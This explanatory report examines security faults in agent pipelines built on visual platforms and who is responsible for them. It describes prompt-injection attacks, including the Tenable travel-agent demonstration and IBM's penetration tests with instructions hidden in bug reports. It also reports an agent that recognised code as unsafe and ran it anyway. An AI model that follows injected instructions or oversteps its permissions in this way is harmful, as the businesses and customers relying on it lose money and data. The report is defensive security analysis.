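- **May 2025.** Attackers had already used the flaw to take control of servers and mine cryptocurrency, according to a researcher quoted in SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*.
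- **March 2026.** The copy of CISA's entry kept by GCVE (2026), a public catalogue of flaws, describes a problem with shared workflows.
- **July 2026.** Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) told users to update.
- **August 2026.** ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported another addition. The flaw let outsiders take over default installations, according to Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*.

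*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using another Langflow flaw by September. Version 1.9.0 had fixed the March flaw, but owners needed 1.9.1 for the July flaw and a version newer than 1.10.0 for the August one. Version 1.13.0 then fixed two more critical flaws, according to *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026). Meanwhile, the number of Langflow installations on the public internet grew by 169% in nine months (Censys, 2026).

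The March flaw came from a feature that needed no login by design, because it lets Langflow's users publish a workflow for anyone to run. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017*, the official record of the flaw, the server also accepted a visitor's own version of the workflow, including any code in it. Langflow had fixed the 2025 flaw by adding a login to a different route into the software, which left this route unprotected.

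Flowise has had similar trouble. An April entry from CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer security centre, records attacks on a Flowise flaw with the maximum severity score. CISA hadn't listed the flaw at that point. Rankiteo's *Critical Flowise RCE Vulnerability Actively Exploited, Thousands of Systems at Risk* cites an estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 public Flowise instances from VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, but nobody knew how many had the flaw. VulnCheck had seen only limited activity.

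### Keys that open too much

n8n stores the credentials for every service it connects to, so an attacker who takes over the shop's server could also get into its email, customer records and payment account. In January 2026, attackers published n8n add-ons disguised as ordinary connections to other services. At least eight of them stole credentials while workflows ran, according to Hinton. A builder could have installed one without making any wiring mistake.

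LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models and holds the keys for all of them. Some owners never change the manual's example administrator key, so anyone who has read the manual can get in, even if the gateway has a login page. Researchers at the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026).

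The shop's owner can limit the damage by giving n8n a separate payment key that can only issue refunds and by setting a daily limit with the payment company.

### Ten mistakes Microsoft finds in Copilot Studio

In February, Microsoft (2026) listed ten common misconfigurations that its security researchers see in real organisations' agents. Most start as shortcuts.

| What Microsoft finds | How it happens | Main remedy |
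|---|---|---|
| Agent shared with the whole organisation | Broad sharing is quick | Limit how widely builders can share |
| No login | Builder turned it off for testing or thought it was optional | Require a login for all agents |
| Risky direct web requests | Builder copied a sample or wanted flexibility | Use Microsoft's ready-made connections |
| Email to outsiders, or to addresses the model chooses | Builder added email for tests or notifications | Fix the recipients or require approval |
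| Unused agents, connections and actions | People forgot about them | Review and retire them |
| Agent runs with its builder's permissions | It was convenient during testing | Use each user's own permissions |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Builder pasted them in while debugging | Store them in a key vault |
| MCP tools that nobody reviews | Builder copied them from another agent or left them connected | Approve and review each one |
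| No instructions | Builder left them out or incomplete | Write clear instructions |
| No active owner | The owner left the organisation | Find a new owner or retire the agent |

The list doesn't include a missing check as a separate fault, but the remedies include checks such as human approval for risky actions and protection against prompt injection while the agent runs.

In Microsoft's example, someone on a support team connects a help desk agent to a company database and turns off the login because only employees are supposed to use the agent. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten risks in this agent. Anyone with the link could ask it about the data, and a jailbreak check might not block a polite question.

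A related fault involves the demonstration website that Copilot Studio provides for testing. When the site requires no login, anyone with the link can use the agent. Pluto Security, which publishes advice on securing Copilot Studio, puts this first on its list of things to fix and advises against using the site for agents in production.

Copilot Studio warns builders who turn off the login, both during design and at publication. Its defaults for permissions are less clear. Microsoft describes each user's own credentials as the default for tools, but says in the same post that some tools use the builder's by default, so builders should check the setting on every tool. If the kitchenware shop had staff, an assistant that ran with the owner's permissions could let a weekend temp read the accounts.

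### A travel agent that gave away a trip

In December 2025, the security company Tenable demonstrated the risk of letting anyone who can message an agent use its tools. Its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent, made without code, that could access credit card details and make bookings. With a simple prompt injection, the researchers got the agent to reveal card details and book a trip for $0.

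The harm occurred only in a demonstration. Copilot Studio's protection against prompt injection is on by default, so it probably missed this attack. Limits on the lookup and booking tools, like those suggested for the shop's order lookup and refunds, would have mattered more. Microsoft can't easily add these limits through a software update, because it doesn't know which field holds the price or which records belong to which customer.

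### What penetration testers found in two company systems

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. Their team at IBM Research carried out the tests in 2025 on companies' own agent products. Professional developers had built both products under stricter rules than most open-source projects have.

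The first was an assistant that fixed bugs in software projects on GitHub. Anyone could report a bug, and the assistant started work when a project owner put a special tag on the report. It could read the project's files and run commands from an approved list. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct.

The testers hid instructions in bug reports that looked normal on the web page, but the assistant received the full text. A project owner could read the page carefully, see nothing wrong and add the tag. The development team had treated the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", but the owner gave that consent before the assistant had proposed any actions and without seeing everything it would read. In the shop, this would be like approving a refund from a screen that left out half of the order's notes.

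The check on commands also failed. It compared each command with lists of allowed and forbidden text, but some allowed commands had little-known features that could run other commands. The testers used these to take control of the server, where they could reach copies of other customers' projects. The company's monitoring didn't raise an alarm, because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

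The second system is more relevant to visual platforms. It let users assemble chatbot agents from a library of tools, add their own tools and publish the result at a public web address. The platform's developers set few restrictions because they assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into real use. But the design did not require this, and users could publish an agent through the same feature they used to build it.

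The testers asked an agent to write code that would give them control of the server. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A screen for testing custom tools also let users run code directly, without the model, so any check on the agent's messages would have missed it. Files stayed on the server between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

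Eykholt and colleagues reported the problems to the people responsible, with the technical details needed to fix them. They recommend running agents' code in an isolated environment, limiting each tool according to the user and the task, and checking the agent's inputs and outputs. They think ordinary developers and users can't be expected to know all this, and want researchers to supply ready-made protection that requires no expertise.

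More settings won't necessarily help. The team also examined OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026 and found detailed lists of what each user, session and tool may do. The lists overlap, and complicated rules determine which one takes precedence. An owner can easily write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended, and an automatic audit may not detect the mistake.

The two tests show that professional development and review didn't prevent basic mistakes. Two tests are too few to show how common such faults are, and both systems may have changed since 2025.

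### How far to trust these numbers

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the faults they describe, including Intruder, Censys, Tenable and Microsoft. Their findings can still be accurate, and Marr and Censys acknowledge limits in their data. But these companies tend to look for what their products can detect, such as a missing login or an old version number.

The totals also depend heavily on the counting method. In January 2026, Shadowserver counted over 230,000 n8n instances, while Censys reported just over 26,000 exposed hosts. A few weeks earlier, Censys had counted 103,476 potentially vulnerable instances. The two organisations may have been counting different things, such as web addresses and physical servers, so combining their figures or calculating a growth rate from them would be a mistake.

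Many claims come without totals. Microsoft lists ten misconfigurations without counts, so it's unclear how common each one is, and it gives a figure of 15% for MCP servers without the number of servers. Marr gives totals only for hosts with telling names. If VulnCheck's estimate is right, Marr's sample covers about a fifth of the public Flowise instances, and the rest could be better or worse protected. Such scans also miss agents on hosted platforms like Copilot Studio, where a fault in sharing or permissions doesn't show up as an open server.

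There is almost no data on how often pipelines in use have missing or switched-off checks. An n8n server's login and software version don't show which checks its workflows have, since an up-to-date server that requires a login may still have no check on tool results. The study of public n8n templates examined the contents of workflows, but its data didn't show which of them were in use.

Incident reports could fill some of this gap by recording which text each check read, what result it returned and whether the next step used that result. Many companies may not have that information. Eykholt and colleagues found that logs didn't always include the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. If the shop's log kept only the customer's message and the final reply, the owner couldn't tell after a wrong refund whether a check on the order record had missed the hidden instructions, failed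 to run, or never been added.

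## Who is responsible when a check is missing

Suppose someone types a hidden instruction into the notes field of an order for a $60 kettle. The customer later asks the shop's agent when the parcel will arrive. The agent looks up the order, follows the instruction and refunds the $60. The pipeline has a check on the customer's message and another on the agent's reply, but none on tool results such as the order lookup.

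The person who planted the instruction is most to blame. If refunds go only to the card that paid, the shop at least knows who has the money and can ask for it back. But several other parties could have prevented the loss, and they may disagree about which of them should have.

### What each party can see and change

Suppose an employee built the assistant from a template and the shop's owner is the employer. In a one-person shop, the owner would be both builder and employer.

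| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that reaches the model, if it hosts the model | The model, and any filter on its own service |
| Platform | The blocks, lines and settings, if it hosts the pipeline, and faults that many pipelines share | The available blocks, the defaults and the warnings |
| Template author | The original design | The original, but usually not copies that people have already made |
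| Builder | The canvas, the logs and how the shop's order records work | The wiring, tools, checks and limits |
| Employer | What the assistant is for and what a mistake would cost | Who may build, which accounts the agent can use and when it goes live |
| Customer | The conversation and the customer's own order | Only the text the customer writes |

The platform has data showing that an order lookup feeds an agent with a refund tool, but not that customers write part of the order record. The employee knows that customers write part of it, but may not know that a model can follow instructions in a notes field. In that case, neither has all the information needed to notice the missing check.

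The model provider's own filter might have stopped the attack, an example of borrowed safety. But the provider can't see the shop's payment records, so it can't tell whether the refund is due. An honest customer can do little except report a refund they weren't owed.

### What Amazon and Microsoft ask of their customers

Cloud companies usually split security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model", in which the company protects the service and customers protect what they build on it. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies this division to Amazon's newer agent service.

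According to AWS's *Prompt injection security*, Amazon protects the data centres, the networks and the Bedrock service, but responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS compares this with SQL injection, where it supplies a secure database and customers have to write code that keeps an attacker's commands out.

That comparison makes the division of responsibility sound fairer than it is. If David C is right that programmers may never fix prompt injection as fully as SQL injection, Amazon's customers may have a duty that nobody can ever fully meet.

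AWS's recommended steps also leave a gap, because none of them mentions tool results. They include validating user input, testing the application, attaching a guardrail to the agent and limiting permissions, which could have kept the agent away from the refund tool. In separate guidance on agents, AWS calls filters for prompt attacks "an essential requirement", but the customer has to enable them.

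Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that uses it, and people's use of the application. Whoever does the work in a layer is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft says the application layer should have a safety system that inspects the content of prompts and any exchange with plugins or data connectors. Such a system would cover the order record. Microsoft also advises organisations to start with finished products, which require the least expertise.

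In its *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft takes responsibility for the safety systems in finished products such as Copilot. Customers who build their own applications are accountable for plugin settings and for the application's safety systems. Copilot Studio doesn't fit neatly into either group, because Microsoft lists it as part of the Copilot family but people use it to build agents. An employee could easily assume from this that Microsoft looks after the safety of the shop's assistant. Pluto Security divides responsibility for a running agent between Microsoft, which manages the software that runs it, and the customer, who owns its document sources and tool connections.

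Microsoft's strongest demands are in the code of conduct that business customers must follow to use its AI services. Microsoft can cut off customers who break it. Customers must put "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs", including the actions their applications take, and test those applications continuously. If a system acts with little human involvement, they must also let people monitor it and intervene, especially when an action is irreversible. The code doesn't specify whether "inputs" include tool results, so the employee, who put one check on the message and another on the reply, could sincerely believe that the shop complies.

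Some of these duties fall on people who can't assess them. Microsoft's transparency note for Foundry's agent service includes, as an example of an intended user, a local boutique owner whose agent recommends gifts. In the same note, Microsoft says the customer's organisation must evaluate the safety of its agents, even those it builds from Microsoft's own samples. Microsoft also accepts no responsibility for customers' use of outside tools. It recommends three automated evaluations, which measure whether an agent understands requests, picks the right tools and keeps to its task. None of them specifically tests whether the agent resists hidden instructions.

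Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio gives more practical advice. It recommends testing in an isolated environment before launch and adding approval steps for financial transactions. An approval step would have held the kettle refund. But the card addresses this advice to "end-users", who in the shop would be the customers. In one online copy, the passage on why people might rely too heavily on Copilot Studio still contains an instruction for the writer to explain the product's limitations.

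Aisha Hasan, a product manager at Microsoft, says the company is giving generative AI to "people with little to no technical background". A boutique owner can require approval for refunds without understanding prompt injection, so it is reasonable to make the owner responsible for that check. The owner would find it much harder to decide whether a sample agent is safe to connect to a payment account.

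### An industry attempt to name one party for each job

In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a more detailed division of responsibility, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. It separates an AI system into five layers and is meant to give each activity exactly one accountable party. Its main example is a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data after a prompt injection gets past its guardrails. The last column applies the same division to the kettle.

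| Party | What it is accountable for in CoSAI's example | What that would mean for the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses | The model followed a note in an order record |
| Cloud or AI platform | Infrastructure that contains the damage | The attack stayed within one shop's pipeline |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input validation and limits on data access | No check read the order record |
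| Organisation using the chatbot | Deciding what data it can reach, and planning for incidents | The owner let it read the notes and had no plan for a wrong refund |

The model provider usually blames the settings, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. CoSAI wants to replace this with a division of responsibility, which would at least give each of them something to fix.

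But the CoSAI framework is inconsistent about who is responsible for the refund tool. Its list of roles gives the agent platform provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution and the application developer a supporting role. A later table makes the developer accountable for the application's safety systems, with the agent platform only supporting them. The platform and the shop could therefore each cite the framework to argue that the other was responsible.

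Responsibility also shifts as an agent becomes more independent. If a person approves the agent's plans or actively supervises its work, the application developer is accountable for the approval steps and guardrails. If people only deal with exceptions, the agent platform shares accountability with the developer.

Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above $100. A $250 refund would fall under the first arrangement, and the $60 refund probably under the second. The platform would then carry more responsibility for refunds too small for the owner to review. This sensibly covers actions that no person sees, but it conflicts with CoSAI's principle of one accountable party.

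The framework also assumes a fairly large organisation. In its sample emergency plan, an incident commander can halt an agent, and an executive or head of security can shut it down. In the shop, the owner would have to do both jobs, and might be asleep when the agent needs to be stopped.

### The EU AI Act: when the shop becomes a provider

Companies can write their documents as they like, but the EU AI Act is binding. The law firm Cooley notes that it applies worldwide to businesses that place AI on the EU market. Its duties depend mainly on two roles:

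- A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under the provider's own name.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the Act's providers and deployers "developers" and "users", but one business can be both. If the kitchenware shop operates in the EU, it is probably both, because it built the assistant and uses it to serve customers under its own name. The Act doesn't define how much assembly counts as development. A shop that only changed the greeting on a finished agent could argue that the platform is the provider. That argument is weaker for a shop that chose the model, tools and instructions. The employee who builds the assistant normally has neither role, because they are acting on the shop's behalf.

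The Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as sorting family emails with an agent they built. The shop isn't exempt, even if the owner built the assistant at home in their spare time, because it uses the assistant for business.

Most of the Act's safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. A refund assistant isn't on that list. But the Act's value-chain rules make a business the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

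- it puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk

If the employee copied the shop's assistant and changed it to rank job applicants, the third rule would apply. The shop would take on responsibilities including risk management, human oversight and protection against attacks. The original provider would normally have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Microsoft advises Foundry customers to avoid uses that affect people's access to employment, but it is unclear whether that advice would count as ruling them out.

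The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components that specifies the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. A small business that builds a high-risk system with open-source blocks could therefore have the full duties of a provider but no supplier required to help it.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

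AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, points out that providers of systems that interact directly with people got no extra time. Since 2 August 2026, these providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text also have to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. For systems already on the market before 2 August, the marking requirement began on 2 December.

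The model's provider must also document, for businesses that build on the model, what it can and can't do, with some exceptions for open-source models. So the Act gives the shop's customers a right to know that the assistant is AI, and may give the shop some information about the model, but it doesn't require anyone to check the notes field of an ordinary refund assistant.

Data protection law could have mattered more if the hidden instruction had made the agent reveal another customer's address. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the shop to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, whether or not it uses AI.

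### The Product Liability Directive: defective software from 9 December

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies through national laws, covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

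A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider how people will foreseeably use it, how it may interact with other products, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to its safety. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a link between the two, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

The Directive wouldn't help the shop recover its $60. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. It excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used exclusively for work.

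Suppose instead that the shop sells a connected kettle with an assistant that can switch it on. A hidden instruction in a recipe makes the assistant switch on an empty kettle, which starts a fire. The customer could claim for burns or a damaged kitchen and argue that the product was defective because nothing checked the recipe or limited when the kettle could run.

An injured customer's most obvious claim would be against the kettle's manufacturer. The supplier of a defective software component could also be liable if the manufacturer had agreed to include it. A business that substantially modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control could count as a manufacturer too. None of them could use a contract to limit its liability to the customer.

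The Directive also makes it easier to bring a claim about a complicated system. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is at least likely and the case is so technically complex that the customer would have excessive difficulty proving it. Logs of each check's inputs and results could therefore help either side.

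A manufacturer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence would be hard to use for a missing check against prompt injection, since governments, vendors and researchers have all warned about it. A new attack that got past a good check would be a more difficult case.

### Moffatt v Air Canada: answering for the chatbot's words

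A small Canadian case involved a simpler problem, a chatbot giving a customer wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to find a flight. The airline's chatbot wrongly answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline didn't allow applications after travel, and this policy was on another page of the website, which the chatbot's answer linked to.

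Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another.

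In February 2024, the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. CoSAI gives the total payment as C$812.02. Damages were C$650.88 of that, and the rest was interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, at home or abroad, but its reasoning would apply well to the shop. If the assistant promises an honest customer a 60-day return period, the owner can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the assistant. The customer doesn't need to know which platform the shop uses or which check was missing.

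The hidden instruction differs from Moffatt's case because the shop is the victim. Moffatt also relied on the chatbot honestly. By contrast, CoSAI mentions a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. Someone who does this would struggle to claim that they reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal also did not decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from its chatbot's supplier, and the shop's owner would have the same question about the platform.

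### Official guidance on dividing the work

In January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that use agents. Conventus Law describes the guidance as non-binding, so the shop wouldn't break the law by ignoring it. The guidance covers agents from outside suppliers as well as those an organisation builds itself, and Marketing-Interactive reports that people remain accountable for what agents decide.

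Under the framework, organisations should divide responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), its primary defence against harmful actions is to limit an agent's tools, permissions and scope of action. For the shop, this would mean capping refunds before working on a better classifier.

It also recommends testing an agent's entire workflow and introducing the agent gradually, at first only for certain users or features, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Testing the whole workflow could have revealed the kettle problem if the test included a harmless mock instruction in an order note, but testing only customers' messages would have missed it.

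End users have duties too, but the organisation has to prepare them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists what users should know: what the agent can do, which data it can access and what their own responsibilities are. This works for an employee who approves refunds, but it would be unfair to expect a customer asking about a parcel to supervise the agent.

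*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and others, places more responsibility on suppliers. It says suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, because users often can't see or understand the risks in a system they buy. It also says default settings should protect against common threats, and a supplier that can't remove a risk should explain it and how to use the component safely.

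Under this guidance, the shop's platform should at least warn builders that tool results can contain hidden instructions. A warning deep in a manual would do this poorly if the person connecting the refund tool never sees it.

The US standards agency, NIST, has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that covers organisations using AI as well as those developing it. CoSAI says that NIST's framework sets out what to do, while CoSAI's own framework sets out who should do it. A shop owner could follow NIST's advice and still not know whether the platform was responsible for the order-note check.

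Even professional developers find this difficult. Gao and colleagues studied developers who reuse AI models and found that the main obstacle to preventing failures was insufficient policy and regulatory guidance. They recommend a practical checklist that policymakers and researchers keep up to date. They also mention UL 3115, a 2026 safety outline from Underwriters Laboratories that covers digital products such as customer service applications with language models. A recognised standard could help a court decide what level of safety a person is entitled to expect, but only if the standard tests for problems like the order note.

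### The case for making the platform answer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. On a visual platform, that may well be the company that runs the platform.

Suppose 10,000 small businesses connect an order lookup to an agent with a refund tool. If each owner needs three hours to discover the risk and add a check, they spend 30,000 hours in total. If the platform instead spends 500 hours building a warning and a ready-made check, and each owner spends five minutes answering a question about who can write to the records, the total is about 1,333 hours. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large enough that the platform's approach would still take less time if the estimates were well off.

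The platform operator can also see problems that no single customer can. For example, it can spot a likely attack from 50 similar refunds at different shops, when each shop would see only one wrong refund and take it for bad luck. The operator also chooses the default settings, which many builders never change.

In *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, Microsoft's internal IT department similarly argues that the tools the company's staff use to create agents should include guardrails "out of the box", so that the agents are "essentially self-governing". If Microsoft's employees need these guardrails, the staff of a kitchenware shop surely do too.

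But the platform would still have to ask each shop who can write to its records, and blocking every tool result that looked suspicious would break many harmless pipelines. A company that publishes open-source software for people to run on their own servers may not see the pipelines they build with it.

Full liability could also make platforms withdraw useful features. If a platform had to repay every wrong refund, it might offer payment tools only to large companies, or charge small shops more. Owners would have less reason to set a spending limit if the platform covered their losses.

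In the kettle case, the argument for holding the platform responsible is strong if the platform let the employee connect the refund tool with no warning and no easy way to check the order record. The argument is much weaker if the platform asked whether outsiders could write in the record and the employee answered no.

### The case for making the builder or employer answer

The shop decided to let an agent issue refunds, and it benefits when the agent saves staff time. It also knows that customers fill in the notes field, that kettles cost $60 and that a normal day has two or three refunds. A platform can't set a sensible daily limit without that knowledge.

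A shop can be held responsible even if its owner doesn't understand prompt injection. Any owner can foresee that an assistant might refund the wrong order, and can guard against that with an approval step or a cap on refunds. The same limits would reduce the loss from a hidden instruction. It is therefore fairer to blame the owner for letting the agent issue unlimited refunds than for failing to detect a particular attack.

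The employer, rather than the employee, should usually be responsible for a missing check. The employer assigned the work, chose whether to pay for training or a review, and could have kept the payment account separate. In many legal systems, employers are also liable to outsiders for what their employees do at work. Making an employee personally responsible would mostly discourage people from reporting mistakes.

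Employers may still have trouble supervising builders. Pluto Security observes that a typical organisation has far more people who can build in Copilot Studio than administrators, and that the product has no step where an administrator approves each agent's settings. Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, lets IT staff set policies and disable agents that don't support the required controls. But Microsoft says Agent 365 doesn't enforce how agents behave while they run. An administrator could therefore approve the shop's agent as properly registered without learning that no check reads the order record.

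The main objection to making builders responsible is that it doesn't make them able to add the checks. User studies suggest that non-technical builders can fix a problem when they understand the instructions, but often can't otherwise. If a rule made every shop owner responsible for checking tool results, many could sign contracts accepting that responsibility while very few added the checks.

Platform developers and users may also each rely on the other to add safeguards. The developers of the agent-building platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested left safeguards to its users, but users who see a "publish" button may assume that safeguards are already built in.

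In the kettle case, the employer should be held responsible for allowing refunds without a limit or review. Blaming the shop for the missing check itself is harder to justify if the canvas showed no place to put one and the manual never mentioned the risk.

### Dividing responsibility by who controls each placement

A third approach is to ask who controlled the point where a check could have stopped the refund. Different parties can then be responsible for the same $60 loss, depending on how it happened.

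| What happened | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The platform offered no practical way to check tool results and gave no warning | The platform |
| The platform offered a check but left it off, and said nothing when the employee connected the refund tool | The platform for the missing warning, and the employer for the lack of a refund limit |
| The employee dismissed a clear warning | The employer |
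| The check timed out, and the platform let the refund through under a default it hadn't documented | The platform |
| A template's author advertised it as ready for live payments, but it had no check on order records | The author for the claim, and the employer for launching it untested |
| The model provider promised a filter for hidden instructions, then removed it without notice | The model provider |

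This approach is the fairest of the three because it bases each party's duty on something that party could have done. It also gives every party a reason to improve its own part, since the platform can reduce its share of the responsibility by adding a warning, and the employer can do so by setting a limit.

It is hard to decide what counts as control. n8n could argue that a check was possible because the employee could have moved the order lookup into a second workflow, though a beginner would be unlikely to think of that. A fair test would be whether someone with the employee's experience could reasonably have found and used that option. Courts would still have to decide what is reasonable, as they do in many other kinds of case.

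The approach also needs a record of what each check did. The platform is usually best placed to keep one, so it could be held responsible by default if it hosts the pipeline and keeps no record. The employer could be held responsible if it switched logging off.

Such an investigation would cost far more than a $60 refund, though. As a practical arrangement, the shop could deal with its customers first, as Air Canada had to, and the businesses behind the assistant could settle the cost among themselves afterwards. An honest customer who received a wrong answer would then need to contact only one business.

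That second step depends on the contracts. If the platform's terms exclude claims for lost money, the shop may recover nothing, even when the platform's default caused the problem. Larger customers can negotiate, and CoSAI advises organisations with fully autonomous agents to require accountability clauses from agent providers. A kitchenware shop that signs up online with a credit card will probably have to accept the standard terms.
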